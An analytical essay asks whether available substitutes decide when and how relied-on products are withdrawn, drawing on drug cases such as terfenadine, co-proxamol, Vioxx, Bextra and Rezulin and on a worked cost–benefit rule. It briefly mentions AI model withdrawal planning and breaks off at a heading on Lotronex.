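# Do substitutes decide whether a relied-on product can be withdrawn? Medicines, devices and AI models

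## The claim, and what counts as a substitute

A product withdrawal is the permanent removal of a product from the market or from use, whether the maker chooses it or a regulator orders it. Withdrawals are hardest when many people depend on the product, such as a medicine they take every day, an infant formula, or an AI model that a company has built into its work. Withdrawing such a product ends both its harm and its benefit, and users must find a substitute or go without.

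One explanation for why some withdrawals go quietly and others stall is that users, doctors and regulators resist, delay or undo a withdrawal when users have no good alternative. The painkiller Vioxx left the market in 2004, when patients had many other painkillers to choose from, whereas Philips recalled its breathing devices in 2021 with too few replacements available. In June 2010, during the dispute over the diabetes drug Avandia, Medical Xpress (2010) suggested that the existence of a safer rival, Actos, might prove the strongest argument for removing Avandia. AI developers face a similar problem. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a paper on incident response for the most capable AI models, covers contingency plans for cases in which keeping a released model available becomes very dangerous.

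Withdrawal differs from a recall, in which the maker calls back sold units for repair, replacement or refund and the product may later return. It also differs from a suspension, which is meant to be temporary. A phase-out is a withdrawal with a deadline, to give users time to switch. Published counts do not all define withdrawal the same way. *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries* leaves out medicines that regulators removed only temporarily. *US postmarketed drug removals* separates drugs that their makers discontinued from drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew, although the toxicities in the two groups can be similar.

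### Whether, when and in what form

Substitutes may determine whether a product is withdrawn, when it is withdrawn, and what form the withdrawal takes (all at once, in phases, or with exemptions for users who cannot switch). Evidence for one of these three claims is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The allergy drug terfenadine, sold in the US as Seldane, is the clearest case for the claim about timing. FDA approved it in May 1985, and it was the first antihistamine on the US market that caused no more drowsiness than a placebo in trials. The body converts almost all of it into fexofenadine, the compound that relieves the allergy. If another drug or liver disease blocks the conversion, terfenadine builds up in the blood and can cause a fatal heart rhythm. FDA knew of this danger for years. The label carried a boxed warning from 1992, and the maker sent three warning letters to health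 professionals between 1990 and 1996, yet some patients still received terfenadine together with drugs that block its conversion. FDA still considered terfenadine safe, meaning that its benefits outweighed its risks.

In July 1996 FDA approved fexofenadine as a medicine in its own right, under the name Allegra. Less than six months later, FDA's *Terfenadine; Proposal To Withdraw Approval of Two New Drug Applications* (1997) proposed ending terfenadine's approval and gave the new drug as the reason. Patients could now get essentially all of terfenadine's benefit without its heart risk, although that risk had not grown.

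Two other antihistamines that caused no extra drowsiness, astemizole and loratadine, had been on sale since 1988 and 1993, but FDA had not thought them enough. The agency reasoned that patients respond differently to different molecules, so some might tolerate terfenadine but not the other two. It took a drug that gave every group of patients the same benefit to settle the matter.

Even then, terfenadine stayed on the market for a time. Its maker, Hoechst Marion Roussel, also sold Seldane-D, which combined terfenadine with a decongestant, and no approved product combined fexofenadine with one. FDA considered taking fexofenadine and a decongestant as separate pills a minor inconvenience. But the company announced that it would stop distributing both terfenadine products from 1 February 1998 only after FDA had approved Allegra-D, which combined fexofenadine with a decongestant, in December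 1997 (FDA, 1998). The formal order took effect on 4 November 1998.

The notice is strong evidence because FDA conceded in it that the same risk had been acceptable the year before. But it is also the agency's legal justification, and other factors made this withdrawal easy. Hoechst Marion Roussel owned both the old drug and its replacement, so it stood to lose less than a firm without a replacement to sell. FDA had also encouraged the company to develop fexofenadine because terfenadine was dangerous. The hazard therefore helped to produce the substitute, which complicates any simple account in which substitutes lead to withdrawals.

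There is some evidence that terfenadine was not an isolated case. The trade publication Pink Sheet reported in *Medical Advances Get More Chances When Safety Issues Arise* that, among new drugs later withdrawn in the US, "me too" drugs left the market sooner after a safety signal than drugs that were first in their class or a medical advance. This finding concerns how quickly drugs were withdrawn. Because the comparison covers only withdrawn drugs, it cannot show whether substitutes affected whether a drug was withdrawn at all.

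A withdrawal can be gradual, as it was for co-proxamol in Britain. Co-proxamol combined paracetamol with the opioid dextropropoxyphene (propoxyphene in the US), and a fairly small overdose could kill. According to *Six-Year Follow-Up of Impact of Co-proxamol Withdrawal in England and Wales* (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2012), the UK's Committee on Safety of Medicines announced in January 2005 that the drug would be withdrawn by the end of 2007. Doctors were to start no new patients on it and to move existing patients to alternatives. For acute pain, the committee advised paracetamol first, then ibuprofen, then both together. Patients who were hard to move could keep receiving co-proxamol in the meantime. A withdrawal can also end in a limited return. Tysabri, a multiple sclerosis drug, left the market over a rare but serious side effect and came back under restricted distribution. Medical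 Xpress noted that patients with the disease had few other drugs.

### Four ways a substitute fails

A substitute is another product, or another way of doing the job, that gives users most of what the withdrawn product gave. It can be a different kind of thing, such as a therapy in place of a device or a trained person in place of a machine. FDA's *Factors to Consider Regarding Benefit-Risk in Medical Device Product Availability* (2016), non-binding guidance on faulty devices, distinguishes whether another device or therapy could replace the faulty one from whether patients can get it. A substitute's coverage is the share of users who can get it in the time allowed. A fallback is a substitute arranged in advance, such as a second supplier.

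A substitute can fail because it does the job less well. When Novo Nordisk took its long-acting insulin degludec off the German market in January 2016, about 40,000 patients had to switch to another insulin. According to *"Market withdrawals" of medicines in Germany after AMNOG*, diabetes experts considered this a disadvantage for patients because degludec lasted longer and had a different safety profile.

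A substitute can also fail because there is too little of it. Even an equally good product will not help most people if its makers cannot increase production in time.

Switching to a substitute may be slow or expensive. The switching cost is the one-off total of money, time, retraining and lost work involved in the move. Britain's three-year timetable for withdrawing co-proxamol allowed for this, since doctors had to review patients and find each of them another painkiller.

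Finally, the substitute may share the fault that prompted the withdrawal, which in medicines is known as a class effect. Astemizole, one of the alternatives to terfenadine, turned out to cause the same dangerous heart rhythm, and its makers withdrew it worldwide in 1999, according to *Supplementary Material S1*, a set of case files on withdrawn US drugs attached to a preprint. Under FDA's device guidance, staff should establish whether a risk belongs to one device, one manufacturer or the whole industry.

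Whether a substitute shares the original product's fault needs to be checked. Co-proxamol's substitutes were also painkillers on which people can fatally overdose. Hawton and colleagues compared the six years after the withdrawal announcement with the earlier trend in England and Wales. Prescriptions of several alternatives rose, co-codamol by 23% and paracetamol by 16%, but deaths from the other painkillers together did not change significantly. They estimated that there were about 500 fewer suicides involving co-proxamol over the period.

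### When a withdrawal is worth its cost

A simple rule combines these considerations. Let B be what a user gains from the product compared with going without, and H the harm of leaving it in use, averaged over users. Let A be the substitute's benefit minus its harm, K the switching cost, and s the coverage, as a share between 0 and 1. B, H, A and K must be in the same units and cover the same period, such as the years a typical user would have kept the product.

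After a withdrawal, every user loses B. Those who obtain a substitute get back A − K. The average loss per user is therefore

L = B − s(A − K)

and withdrawal is worth it when H is greater than L. Rearranged, coverage must exceed (B − H) / (A − K).

In an invented example, B = 10, H = 4, A = 9 and K = 1. The substitute is nearly as good as the product and easy to adopt, so each user who gets it recovers 8 of the 10 units lost. Coverage must exceed (10 − 4) / (9 − 1), or 75%, for the harm avoided to outweigh the loss. If the substitute carried the same harm of 4 as the product, A would drop from 9 to 5 and each user who switched would recover only 4. The loss would then exceed the harm avoided even if everyone could switch.

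| Coverage | Average loss, safe substitute (A = 9) | Average loss, substitute with the same harm (A = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 7 |
| 100% | 2 | 6 |

*Invented figures. Withdrawal pays only where the loss is below the harm of 4.*

The rule can also justify phase-outs. If only half the users could switch today but 90% could do so in a year, immediate withdrawal would cause an average loss of 6 per user to avoid a harm of 4, while withdrawal in a year would cause a loss of 2.8. Waiting makes sense, though users bear the harm for another year. The rule can justify exemptions too. With 90% coverage, full withdrawal produces an average gain of 4 − 2.8 = 1.2 per user, but the 10% with no substitute lose 10 to avoid a harm of 4. If the regulator can identify them and let them keep the product, the average gain rises to 1.8.

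If H is larger than B, however, withdrawal is worthwhile even without a substitute. The British government came close to saying this about co-proxamol. Public Citizen's *Excerpts from the chronology of U.S. FDA inaction on Propoxyphene (Darvon, Darvocet)* (2010) quotes the government's statement that it had not been possible to find any group of patients for whom the balance of risk and benefit might be positive. Taken literally, that means the drug's benefits could not justify a three-year phase-out. The timetable makes more sense if officials were less sure about some existing patients, or were worried about the problems switching would cause them.

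All of these quantities are hard to measure, and coverage is particularly hard to infer from sales. France withdrew dextropropoxyphene in March 2011. *Use of analgesics in France, following dextropropoxyphene withdrawal* tracked painkillers dispensed in the Rhône-Alpes region between 2009 and 2012. The combination with paracetamol had accounted for 29 defined daily doses, a standard unit of drug volume. Other painkillers of similar strength rose by only 7, and total painkiller use fell by 14%. The dispensing figures are consistent with many patients going without relief they needed, which would mean low coverage, or with many not having needed the drug in the first place, which would mean a low B.

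The rule describes what a careful decision-maker should do, while the claim about substitutes concerns what regulators and companies actually do. FDA's device guidance comes fairly close to the rule. If a faulty device has high benefit and little risk, and patients have no appropriate alternative, FDA may let them keep access to it while the maker fixes the problem. But the guidance also lists uncertainty, patients' preferences and the firm's compliance record, any of which could change a decision.

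### Rival explanations

Four other explanations could account for the same withdrawals. The most obvious is the severity and certainty of the harm. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, in *Post-marketing regulation of medicines withdrawn from the market because of drug-attributed deaths*, reviewed 83 such medicines and found that regulators acted sooner when the first death followed quickly on the first report of the adverse reaction. They judged 96% of the withdrawals justified, using a decision procedure that covers vulnerable groups, monitoring, prevention and the balance of benefit and harm, but has no separate step for substitutes. The number of deaths did not predict how quickly a drug was withdrawn, so severity measured by deaths alone does not fully explain the withdrawals either.

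The US withdrawal of propoxyphene followed stronger evidence of harm, although the drug had been replaceable for a long time. When its maker withdrew Darvon and Darvocet in November 2010, pain specialists called them easily replaceable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Painkillers Darvon, Darvocet withdrawn at FDA request* (2010). In 2009, FDA had declined to follow an outside panel's advice to remove the drug and had instead asked the maker for a new heart study, PBS reported. The FDA (2010) announcement relied on new data of that kind, which showed heart toxicity even at ordinary doses.

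The maker's legal liability may also decide whether a product is withdrawn, and it can work in either direction. A company that fears lawsuits may pull a product even when there are few alternatives. It may also keep selling the product because a withdrawal invites blame. *Pulling a Blockbuster Drug Off the Market* (2007), a US law review note, observes that withdrawing such a drug raises the question of whether profit led the company to overlook the drug's dangers.

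Withdrawal also depends on who has the power to order it and the means to use that power. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) found that only 43 of the 462 products were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in a single country. Withdrawals were significantly rarer in Africa, where many countries lack adequate regulatory capacity. But countries also differ in which alternative drugs they can supply, and the review did not measure that. Sometimes the manufacturer has the power instead of the regulator. Novo Nordisk could stop supplying its insulin in Germany whatever the experts thought of the replacements.

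How organised the users are may matter as well, because patients who can lobby may keep a product on sale, and campaigners may force it off. Campaigning was not enough with propoxyphene, which stayed on sale for 32 years after the consumer group Public Citizen petitioned unsuccessfully for a ban in 1978.

### What would count against the claim

Products that stayed on the market for decades alongside good, safe and plentiful substitutes would be evidence against the claim that substitutes decide whether a product is withdrawn. So would products that regulators removed while many users had no alternative. A product whose harm plainly exceeds its benefit is a poor test, because removing it is right whether or not a substitute exists.

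If the claim about timing is right, withdrawals should cluster after substitutes arrive. Terfenadine's withdrawal fits this pattern. The claim fails where substitutes had long been on sale and the withdrawal followed a new study, a lawsuit or a change of regulator, as with propoxyphene.

The dextropropoxyphene case is also evidence against the claim about form. According to *Use of analgesics in intentional drug overdose presentations to hospital*, Ireland withdrew its version of co-proxamol outright in January 2006, when Britain was only a year into its phase-out, and Sweden had restricted prescribing from 2000. Doctors in all three countries could prescribe other common painkillers. Irish sales of other prescription compound painkillers rose by 48% between 2005 and 2006, which suggests that doctors found replacements quickly without a three-year timetable.

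Countries differ in their regulators, laws and medical habits, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of substitutes. A better test compares two decisions by the same authority, on similar hazards at about the same time, where one product has good substitutes and the other has poor ones. If the authority treats both products alike, something other than substitutes is driving its decisions.

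## Vioxx, 2004: a withdrawal with many alternatives

Vioxx (rofecoxib) was a painkiller for arthritis and acute pain that the US company Merck launched in 1999. It was a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), like ibuprofen and naproxen. NSAIDs reduce pain and swelling by blocking an enzyme called COX-2. The older ones also block a related enzyme, COX-1, which protects the stomach lining, so they can cause ulcers and bleeding. Vioxx and its two US rivals, Celebrex and Bextra, blocked only COX-2 and were called COX-2 inhibitors. They relieved pain no better than the older drugs but were thought to be easier on the stomach.

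That advantage mattered most to patients prone to stomach bleeding, though critics complained that doctors prescribed Vioxx much more widely. *The Economic Benefits of Pharmaceutical Innovations* (Garthwaite, 2012) cites an estimate that 1.3 million Americans were taking Vioxx when Merck withdrew it. They had many alternatives, since almost 50 NSAID medicines were on sale in the US, according to California Healthline's *Pfizer Suspends Sales of Bextra Amid Broader Efforts by FDA*.

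### Merck's decision

The evidence against Vioxx came from APPROVe, a three-year randomised trial that compared 25 mg of the drug with a placebo. Merck (2004) told pharmacists that it designed the trial to test whether Vioxx could prevent colon polyps from recurring. CMAJ (2004), the Canadian Medical Association's journal, reported that patients on long-term Vioxx had twice the heart attack risk of patients on placebo, and that the trial stopped two months early. The extra risk appeared only after 18 months of treatment.

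On 30 September 2004 Merck immediately withdrew Vioxx worldwide and offered to reimburse patients for their unused tablets. FDA had not required this, according to its *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004).

Merck believed it could have kept selling Vioxx with the new data on the label, but it called withdrawal the responsible course "given the availability of alternative therapies, and the questions raised by the data" (PBS, 2004). Merck's statement is direct evidence that substitutes affected its decision. Merck also stood to lose more than terfenadine's maker, which had its own replacement ready, because Vioxx's closest rival, Celebrex, belonged to Pfizer.

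Still, Merck was addressing investors and possible litigants as well as patients, so it had good reason to present the withdrawal as a free and responsible choice. Its shares fell 27% after the announcement, according to KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*. Merck also gave two reasons in one sentence and did not rank them.

### Where Vioxx users went

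*Drug withdrawals and the utilization of therapeutic substitutes* (Collins, Simon and Tennyson, 2013) traces the effects of the withdrawal in two sets of US data. The larger set comes from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and records prescriptions by quarter from 2001 to 2005 in 48 states and Washington DC. It covers about 115 million prescriptions in four groups of drugs: COX-2 inhibitors, older NSAIDs, aspirin-type drugs, and painkillers that do not reduce inflammation.

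They estimated how far each group departed from its earlier trend after the withdrawal, allowing for differences between states and for changes in who was covered. They used data only up to the first quarter of 2005 to exclude the effect of Bextra's withdrawal that April. Celebrex prescriptions rose by about 16%, older NSAIDs by about 9% and other painkillers by 16%. Bextra prescriptions fell by 52%, and prescriptions for COX-2 inhibitors as a group, now without Vioxx, fell by about 27%. Use of older NSAIDs was already growing, and without an adjustment for that trend their estimated rise is 26%.

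Price was no obstacle to switching. In 2004 Medicaid paid an average of $99 for a COX-2 prescription and $7 for an older NSAID. Medicaid's spending on the four groups fell from about $823 million in 2004 to $477 million in 2005.

The second set of data came from a national household survey that followed the same people for two years. Collins and colleagues took 206 people who had used Vioxx in 2004 and looked at what they used in 2005. Many people stop taking a painkiller in any given year, so the researchers compared this group with 288 people who had used Vioxx in 2002 and for whom the drug was still on sale in 2003.

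| Drug used the following year | Vioxx users of 2002 | Vioxx users of 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Any COX-2 inhibitor | 43% | 12% |
| Older NSAID | 16% | 30% |
| Other painkiller | 3% | 6% |
| Aspirin-type drug | 4% | 4% |
| Sum of the four | 66% | 52% |

*Household survey figures from Collins and colleagues, rounded.*

Use of older NSAIDs nearly doubled, but this made up for only part of the drop in COX-2 inhibitors. Among users over 65, the combined shares taking each kind of drug fell from 82% to 52%. These sums count people twice if they took two kinds, so the share taking at least one was probably lower in both periods. Medicaid prescriptions for the four groups fell less, from 23.6 million in 2004 to just under 22 million in 2005, while Medicaid prescriptions for all drugs rose.

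Collins and colleagues suspected that some patients had overreacted and given up drugs that would have helped them. Some may also have been taking Vioxx without much need for it. The label had carried a warning about heart risk since April 2002, and Garthwaite found that the warning reduced Vioxx use without reducing the number of people with joint conditions who worked. The 2005 figures reflect the loss of Vioxx, but also the withdrawal of Bextra and FDA's announcement of new warnings for all NSAIDs, both in April of that year.

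A 2007 study by S. Duratovic, reported in Bütikofer and Skira's *Missing Work is a Pain* (2015), used Norway's prescription registry to follow individual Vioxx users. About 4.5% of Norwegian adults had used Vioxx in the first nine months of 2004. In the three months after the withdrawal, 40% of users moved to another COX-2 inhibitor, about 20% received opioids, and 33% received no painkiller. Two years later, the share receiving none had fallen to 13%.

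The 33% overstates how many patients were left in pain. Only about 30% of Norwegian users had taken Vioxx for three months or more, so many of the others may have recovered, and a prescription registry misses painkillers bought over the counter. The opioid figure is more worrying because opioids can cause dependence and the share doubled in 2005, after Norway stopped paying for the remaining COX-2 inhibitors. However, about a third of long-term Vioxx users had already been getting opioids alongside it.

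Rival drugs do not always gain from a withdrawal. Cawley and Rizzo (2008), whose work Collins and colleagues summarise, studied seven US drug withdrawals between 1997 and 2001 using the same household survey. In most cases, patients used the remaining drugs in the class less the following year, and fewer people started taking them. This happened with drugs for obesity, pain, high blood pressure and irritable bowel syndrome. Rivals of the withdrawn heartburn and cholesterol drugs gained. Cawley and Rizzo argued that rivals are more likely to gain when the withdrawn drug had a large market share and few substitutes, and when the rest of the class did not share its fault.

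Vioxx had a large market share, but its two closest rivals may have had the same fault. Soon after the withdrawal, Pfizer warned that Bextra might also harm the heart. Celebrex looked safer at first. A study published shortly before the withdrawal had found 50% more heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths among Vioxx patients than among Celebrex patients, according to California Healthline's *Merck Announces Plans To Withdraw Arthritis Medication Vioxx From Market*. Celebrex initially gained, but its Medicaid prescriptions fell by about 19% after it received its own warning in April 2005. Patients and doctors may therefore avoid a substitute that is in stock and affordable because they suspect it has the same fault.

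### What the withdrawal cost

Even with so many alternatives, people with painful joints appear to have worked less after Vioxx was withdrawn. Garthwaite used the household survey to compare people aged 55 to 75 with and without joint conditions. Employment followed similar trends in the two groups before September 2004. Afterwards, people with joint conditions became 2.3 percentage points less likely to work relative to the others, once he had allowed for fixed differences between individuals.

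Most people with joint conditions were not taking a COX-2 inhibitor, so the effect on those who were must have been larger than the group's average fall of 2.3 percentage points in the chance of working. Use of these drugs in the group fell by 10.2 percentage points. Dividing 2.3 by 10.2 implies that a person who stopped because of the withdrawal became about 22 percentage points less likely to work. About 41% of people with joint conditions had been working, so this is a fall of more than half. Garthwaite estimated that COX-2 users of this age with joint conditions made up 0.63% of the US labour force, and from this he calculated a loss of 0.35 percentage points in labour force participation and $19 billion in wages in the first year.

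These estimates are very imprecise. The 90% confidence interval for lost wages runs from $521 million to $38 billion, and the main sample had only 2,725 people. The division is valid only if the withdrawal affected work solely by reducing the use of COX-2 inhibitors. Some older workers may have retired sooner than they had planned, which would make the first year's loss larger than the lasting one. Garthwaite pointed out that people still taking these drugs after the 2002 warning may have been those who benefited most.

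Bütikofer and Skira had much more data, from official records of sick leave and disability pensions for about 155,000 Norwegians aged 40 to 60 between 1998 and 2008. Health surveys had asked these people, at around age 40, whether they had chronic joint pain. Before Vioxx arrived, those with joint pain averaged 2.5 days of sick leave per quarter, not counting the first 16 days of an absence, which employers paid for. After the withdrawal, they took about 0.3 to 0.5 days more, relative to people without joint pain.

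The University of Georgia's *Workers fare worse when popular medications leave the market* reports that, in the published version of the study, sickness absence rose by 12 to 16% after Vioxx's withdrawal and the chance of receiving a disability pension rose by 6 to 15%. Vioxx's arrival had reduced absence by less, 7 to 12%. Bütikofer and Skira found no such changes when they compared people with asthma and people with diabetes, whom Vioxx should not have affected, which makes a coincidence less likely.

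The data did not show which individuals had taken Vioxx, so the estimates average over everyone with joint pain, including many who never used it. The effect on actual users was probably larger. But part of the effect may have come from losing the substitutes rather than Vioxx, because Norway ended refunds for all COX-2 inhibitors in May 2005 and the effect on sick leave peaked around 2006.

Losses of this size are surprising for a drug that relieved pain no better than ibuprofen. They probably occurred because ibuprofen was a poor substitute for some patients. Norway allowed doctors to prescribe COX-2 inhibitors only to patients with serious joint disease or chronic pain who also had stomach problems that made other NSAIDs risky. Without these drugs, such patients had to risk bleeding, take weaker painkillers or opioids, or put up with the pain. Substitutes can cover nearly all of a product's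 users but few of the patients who most need it.

Neither study shows that Merck was wrong to withdraw Vioxx, because neither accounts for the heart attacks and strokes that the withdrawal prevented. They measure part of the loss L in the decision rule and leave out the harm H. Norway's patient compensation scheme paid 37 million kroner to 114 patients whom Vioxx had plausibly harmed, including payments to survivors in 19 cases. Bütikofer and Skira estimate the extra sick pay at about 365 million kroner a year. The two sums can't be compared as measures of welfare, because compensation for a death does not capture what was lost.

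### Why Bextra went and Celebrex stayed

The FDA had to decide whether the other drugs in Vioxx's class had the same fault. In February 2005 its advisers supported keeping all three drugs on the market: Celebrex by 31 votes to 1, Bextra by 17 to 13 with two abstentions, and Vioxx by 17 to 15, according to *COX-2 inhibitors* (2005), an article in the French drug bulletin Prescrire.

On 7 April, FDA went against the vote on Bextra and asked Pfizer to withdraw the drug because it considered the overall balance of risk and benefit unfavourable. Pfizer agreed to suspend sales. Bextra caused serious skin reactions as well as heart problems. FDA also cited its lack of any demonstrated advantage over other NSAIDs, as both Prescrire and Public Citizen's newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills News reported. FDA thus explicitly took substitutes into account, giving Bextra's risks more weight because patients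 could get the same benefit from other drugs.

The FDA let Celebrex stay on the market because it concluded that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks in properly selected and informed patients. It asked for a boxed warning, the most serious kind on a US label, on Celebrex and every other prescription NSAID. The drugs that Vioxx and Bextra users were turning to therefore carried some of the same risk, and they could also cause stomach bleeding.

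Public Citizen thought FDA was inconsistent. Its *Petition to Withdraw Celecoxib & Valdecoxib* (Celebrex and Bextra) argued that a drug with a unique risk and no unique benefit must be withdrawn. It said that neither drug had been shown to cause fewer serious stomach problems than older NSAIDs, and that both showed signs of heart damage similar to Vioxx's. After FDA's decision, the group's newsletter objected that Celebrex had no more demonstrated advantage than Bextra.

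The objection is strong if substitutes are supposed to decide whether a drug is withdrawn. The same agency judged Bextra and Celebrex on the same day, and patients on either drug could switch to the same older NSAIDs, so the supply of alternatives cannot explain why Bextra was withdrawn and Celebrex stayed on the market. Differences in the evidence of harm explain it at least in part, since Bextra had the added skin reactions and the panel was far more confident about Celebrex.

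FDA may also have been reluctant to remove the last COX-2 inhibitor on the US market, although it did not give this as a reason. Europe's experience counts against that idea, because Celebrex stayed on the market there even though other COX-2 inhibitors remained. The European Medicines Agency reviewed five of these drugs, including Celebrex and Bextra, and issued revised product information for the other four after Bextra was withdrawn there.

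### Trial evidence, liability and a return that never came

The timing of Vioxx's withdrawal has little to do with substitutes. Older NSAIDs were on sale throughout its five years on the market, and Celebrex had arrived shortly before it. The evidence changed in September 2004. In 2000, the VIGOR trial had found four times as many cardiac events among patients on Vioxx as among patients on naproxen, but scientists could attribute this to naproxen protecting the heart. The APPROVe trial compared Vioxx with a placebo, which ruled out that explanation.

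But the trial left Merck with a choice. Merck believed a new label would have been enough to keep Vioxx on sale, and a narrow majority of FDA's advisers, who voted after APPROVe, were prepared to allow it. When the evidence permits either decision, the availability of alternatives can determine which one a company makes. That fits Merck's own account, and it would also explain why Merck saw no need for a phase-out.

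Fear of lawsuits could also have tipped Merck's decision. After APPROVe, every further prescription would have exposed the company to claims from patients it knew to be at risk. Merck would probably have acted much the same way for this reason as for the one it gave, so its public statement isn't enough to tell them apart. Pfizer kept selling Celebrex despite the legal risk, but the evidence against Celebrex was weaker.

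Merck never brought Vioxx back, although the advisers' vote gave it an opening to do so. Ten of the 32 panel members had worked for the companies concerned, according to a New York Times inquiry that Prescrire cited, and without their votes the panel would have recommended withdrawing both Vioxx and Bextra. Merck would also have had to relaunch a drug with a damaged reputation and a legal risk in a market full of cheaper painkillers. Tysabri, by contrast, had few rivals when it returned.

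Bextra faced a more explicit barrier. According to Pink Sheet's *Bextra Withdrawn At FDA's Request; Pfizer Holds Out Hope For Return*, John Jenkins, who ran FDA's Office of New Drugs, said that Pfizer would have to show a "unique" benefit to justify a return to the US market, so matching the painkillers already on sale would not be enough.

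## Rezulin and Lotronex, 2000: one withdrawn once rivals existed, one brought back

The diabetes drug Rezulin is a better test than Vioxx of what happens when a new substitute arrives, because older painkillers were on sale throughout Vioxx's time on the market. Rezulin left the US market in March 2000, within a year of two similar drugs going on sale. Lotronex, a drug for irritable bowel syndrome (IBS), left that November, although many of its users had found nothing else that worked, and it came back about eighteen months later. FDA handled both drugs, and Janet Woodcock directed its drug centre at the time of each decision.

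### Rezulin before it had rivals

Rezulin (troglitazone) treated type 2 diabetes. It was the first marketed drug in the glitazone class, which helps patients respond to their own insulin. In rare cases it caused liver failure. Warner-Lambert (1997), the US maker, wrote in a letter to doctors dated 1 December 1997 that over 600,000 Americans had already received prescriptions for Rezulin. The company had changed the label a month earlier to call for liver monitoring.

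In Britain, Glaxo Wellcome sold the drug as Romozin and withdrew it that same month, two months after launch. About 5,000 people were using it, and The Independent reported links to six deaths in the United States and Japan. Warner-Lambert called the British withdrawal a temporary suspension. Glaxo Wellcome applied to resume sales, but the British regulator refused in March 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Rejects Diabetes Pill Rezulin's Return*.

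That refusal became public on a Monday, and FDA's advisers met to reconsider Rezulin that Friday. By then FDA had received 43 reports of liver failure, which had led to 28 deaths and seven transplants, according to *Troglitazone to remain on shelves for now*. David Graham, an FDA epidemiologist, put the true number of liver failures at 430 or more, the Los Angeles Times (1999) reported. He also doubted that monitoring could protect patients. He said that fewer than 1% were following the monitoring advice after six months, and that jaundice, usually the first sign of trouble, came too late, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Advised to Restrict Rezulin Use for Diabetes*.

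The panel largely rejected Graham's findings. According to California Healthline's *REZULIN*, the panel agreed unanimously that Rezulin's benefits outweighed its risks when taken with other diabetes drugs, and by 11 to 1 that they did when it was taken with insulin. It voted 8 to 4 to advise FDA to end approval of Rezulin as a stand-alone treatment. Press accounts differ on the separate votes, but in all of them the panel wanted to keep the drug on sale for some patients.

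### The arrival of Avandia and Actos

FDA tightened Rezulin's label again in mid-1999. Within days it approved a second glitazone, SmithKline Beecham's Avandia (rosiglitazone), as *FDA makes labeling changes for Rezulin* reported. A third, Actos (pioglitazone), followed later that year.

In June 1999, John Jenkins, the FDA official who would later set the terms for Bextra's return, said Rezulin was still on sale because its benefits outweighed its risks for certain patients. But he also indicated that FDA would consider whether Rezulin had any remaining use if Avandia proved safer, according to the Los Angeles Times (1999). Avandia had shown virtually no liver toxicity in trials.

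On 21 March 2000 Warner-Lambert withdrew Rezulin at FDA's request. With up to nine months of sales data on Avandia and Actos, two newer drugs, FDA (2000) concluded that they "offer the same benefits as Rezulin without the same risk". California Healthline reported Woodcock as saying that the agency had reversed its position after approving them. Patients were harmed while FDA waited. California Healthline also reported that FDA now linked Rezulin to at least 90 liver failures and 63 deaths, although some of the new reports may have concerned earlier cases.

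Warner-Lambert still maintained that Rezulin's benefits outweighed its risks, and blamed sensational press coverage for making informed decisions impossible. Full-page newspaper advertisements soon urged people coming off Rezulin to ask their doctors for the rival drugs Avandia or Actos, according to The Medical Letter's *Substituting For Troglitazone*.

Little evidence exists on how well patients did after switching. Lindsey, Graham and McMurphy (2003), in *A Retrospective Review of Thiazolidinediones with Development of a Troglitazone Conversion Protocol*, found from records at one US veterans' hospital that 57% of Rezulin patients had reached their blood-sugar goal, compared with 29% of Avandia patients. Patients were not randomly assigned to the drugs, so the gap may reflect differences between the patients. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about FDA's claim that the benefits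 were the same.

### Who decides that something is a substitute

Throughout Rezulin's time on the market, doctors could also treat diabetes with insulin, sulfonylureas (older pills that make the pancreas release more insulin) or metformin, the best-selling diabetes pill, sold as Glucophage. If those drugs counted as substitutes, FDA could have acted in 1997, and the arrival of Avandia does not explain the timing of the withdrawal.

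FDA did not count the older diabetes drugs as substitutes for every patient. Its advisers had recommended keeping Rezulin for people whose diabetes other drugs did not control well. In March 2000, Woodcock referred to safer alternatives within "this important class", meaning the glitazones. FDA had reasoned similarly about terfenadine when it declined to treat two other antihistamines as full replacements.

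Warner-Lambert, however, argued before the 1999 panel that metformin was the more dangerous drug. It cited 20 deaths from lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood, among the first million US patients, according to Pink Sheet. The two drugs looked comparable on official counts, which showed 28 deaths among more than a million Rezulin users, but Rezulin was far worse on Graham's estimate.

Sidney Wolfe, who directed Public Citizen's health research group, reminded the panel of phenformin, another diabetes drug that many specialists had defended for its unique advantages. The FDA had banned it in 1977 after Public Citizen sued. Doctors who prescribe a drug may be slow to accept that anything can replace it, so his example is a reason not to leave the question to them.

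Two weeks before the withdrawal, Public Citizen asked FDA for stronger warnings on all three glitazones, including Rezulin's newer rivals, and called them drugs of questionable effectiveness (*Patients, Doctors Not Warned of Dangers of New Diabetes Drugs*, 2000). FDA had received two reports of liver failure in Avandia patients that its staff considered possibly or probably related to the drug, according to *With demise of Rezulin FDA suggests alternatives*.

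Avandia's more serious problem turned out to be the heart. *Drug safety of rosiglitazone and pioglitazone in France* reports that the European Medicines Agency recommended suspending it in September 2010, after two studies found a higher cardiovascular risk. According to *Thiazolidin-2,4-Dione Scaffold*, FDA restricted the drug the same year and lifted the restriction in 2013, after further trials had eased the concern. FDA's comparison in 2000 had covered liver risk, which it already knew about, and relied on less than a year of sales. A new substitute has a short safety record, so a regulator that withdraws an older drug as soon as one arrives accepts some hazards that nobody has had time to measure.

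Britain's decision in 1997 is harder to fit to the claim, because no other glitazone was on sale there. The regulator may have found the harm unacceptable, or it may have considered the older drugs good enough. Romozin's 5,000 users had been managing without it two months earlier, so they could return to their old treatment with little disruption, while in the US several hundred thousand people had come to rely on the drug.

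Both readings are plausible, which is a problem for the claim. If older drugs count as substitutes when a regulator acts early but not when it acts late, the claim fits every case and so can't explain any of them. Someone has to say before the decision what would count as a substitute. Jenkins came close to doing so in June 1999, when he named Avandia and the finding that would matter.

### Lotronex: a withdrawal without a good alternative

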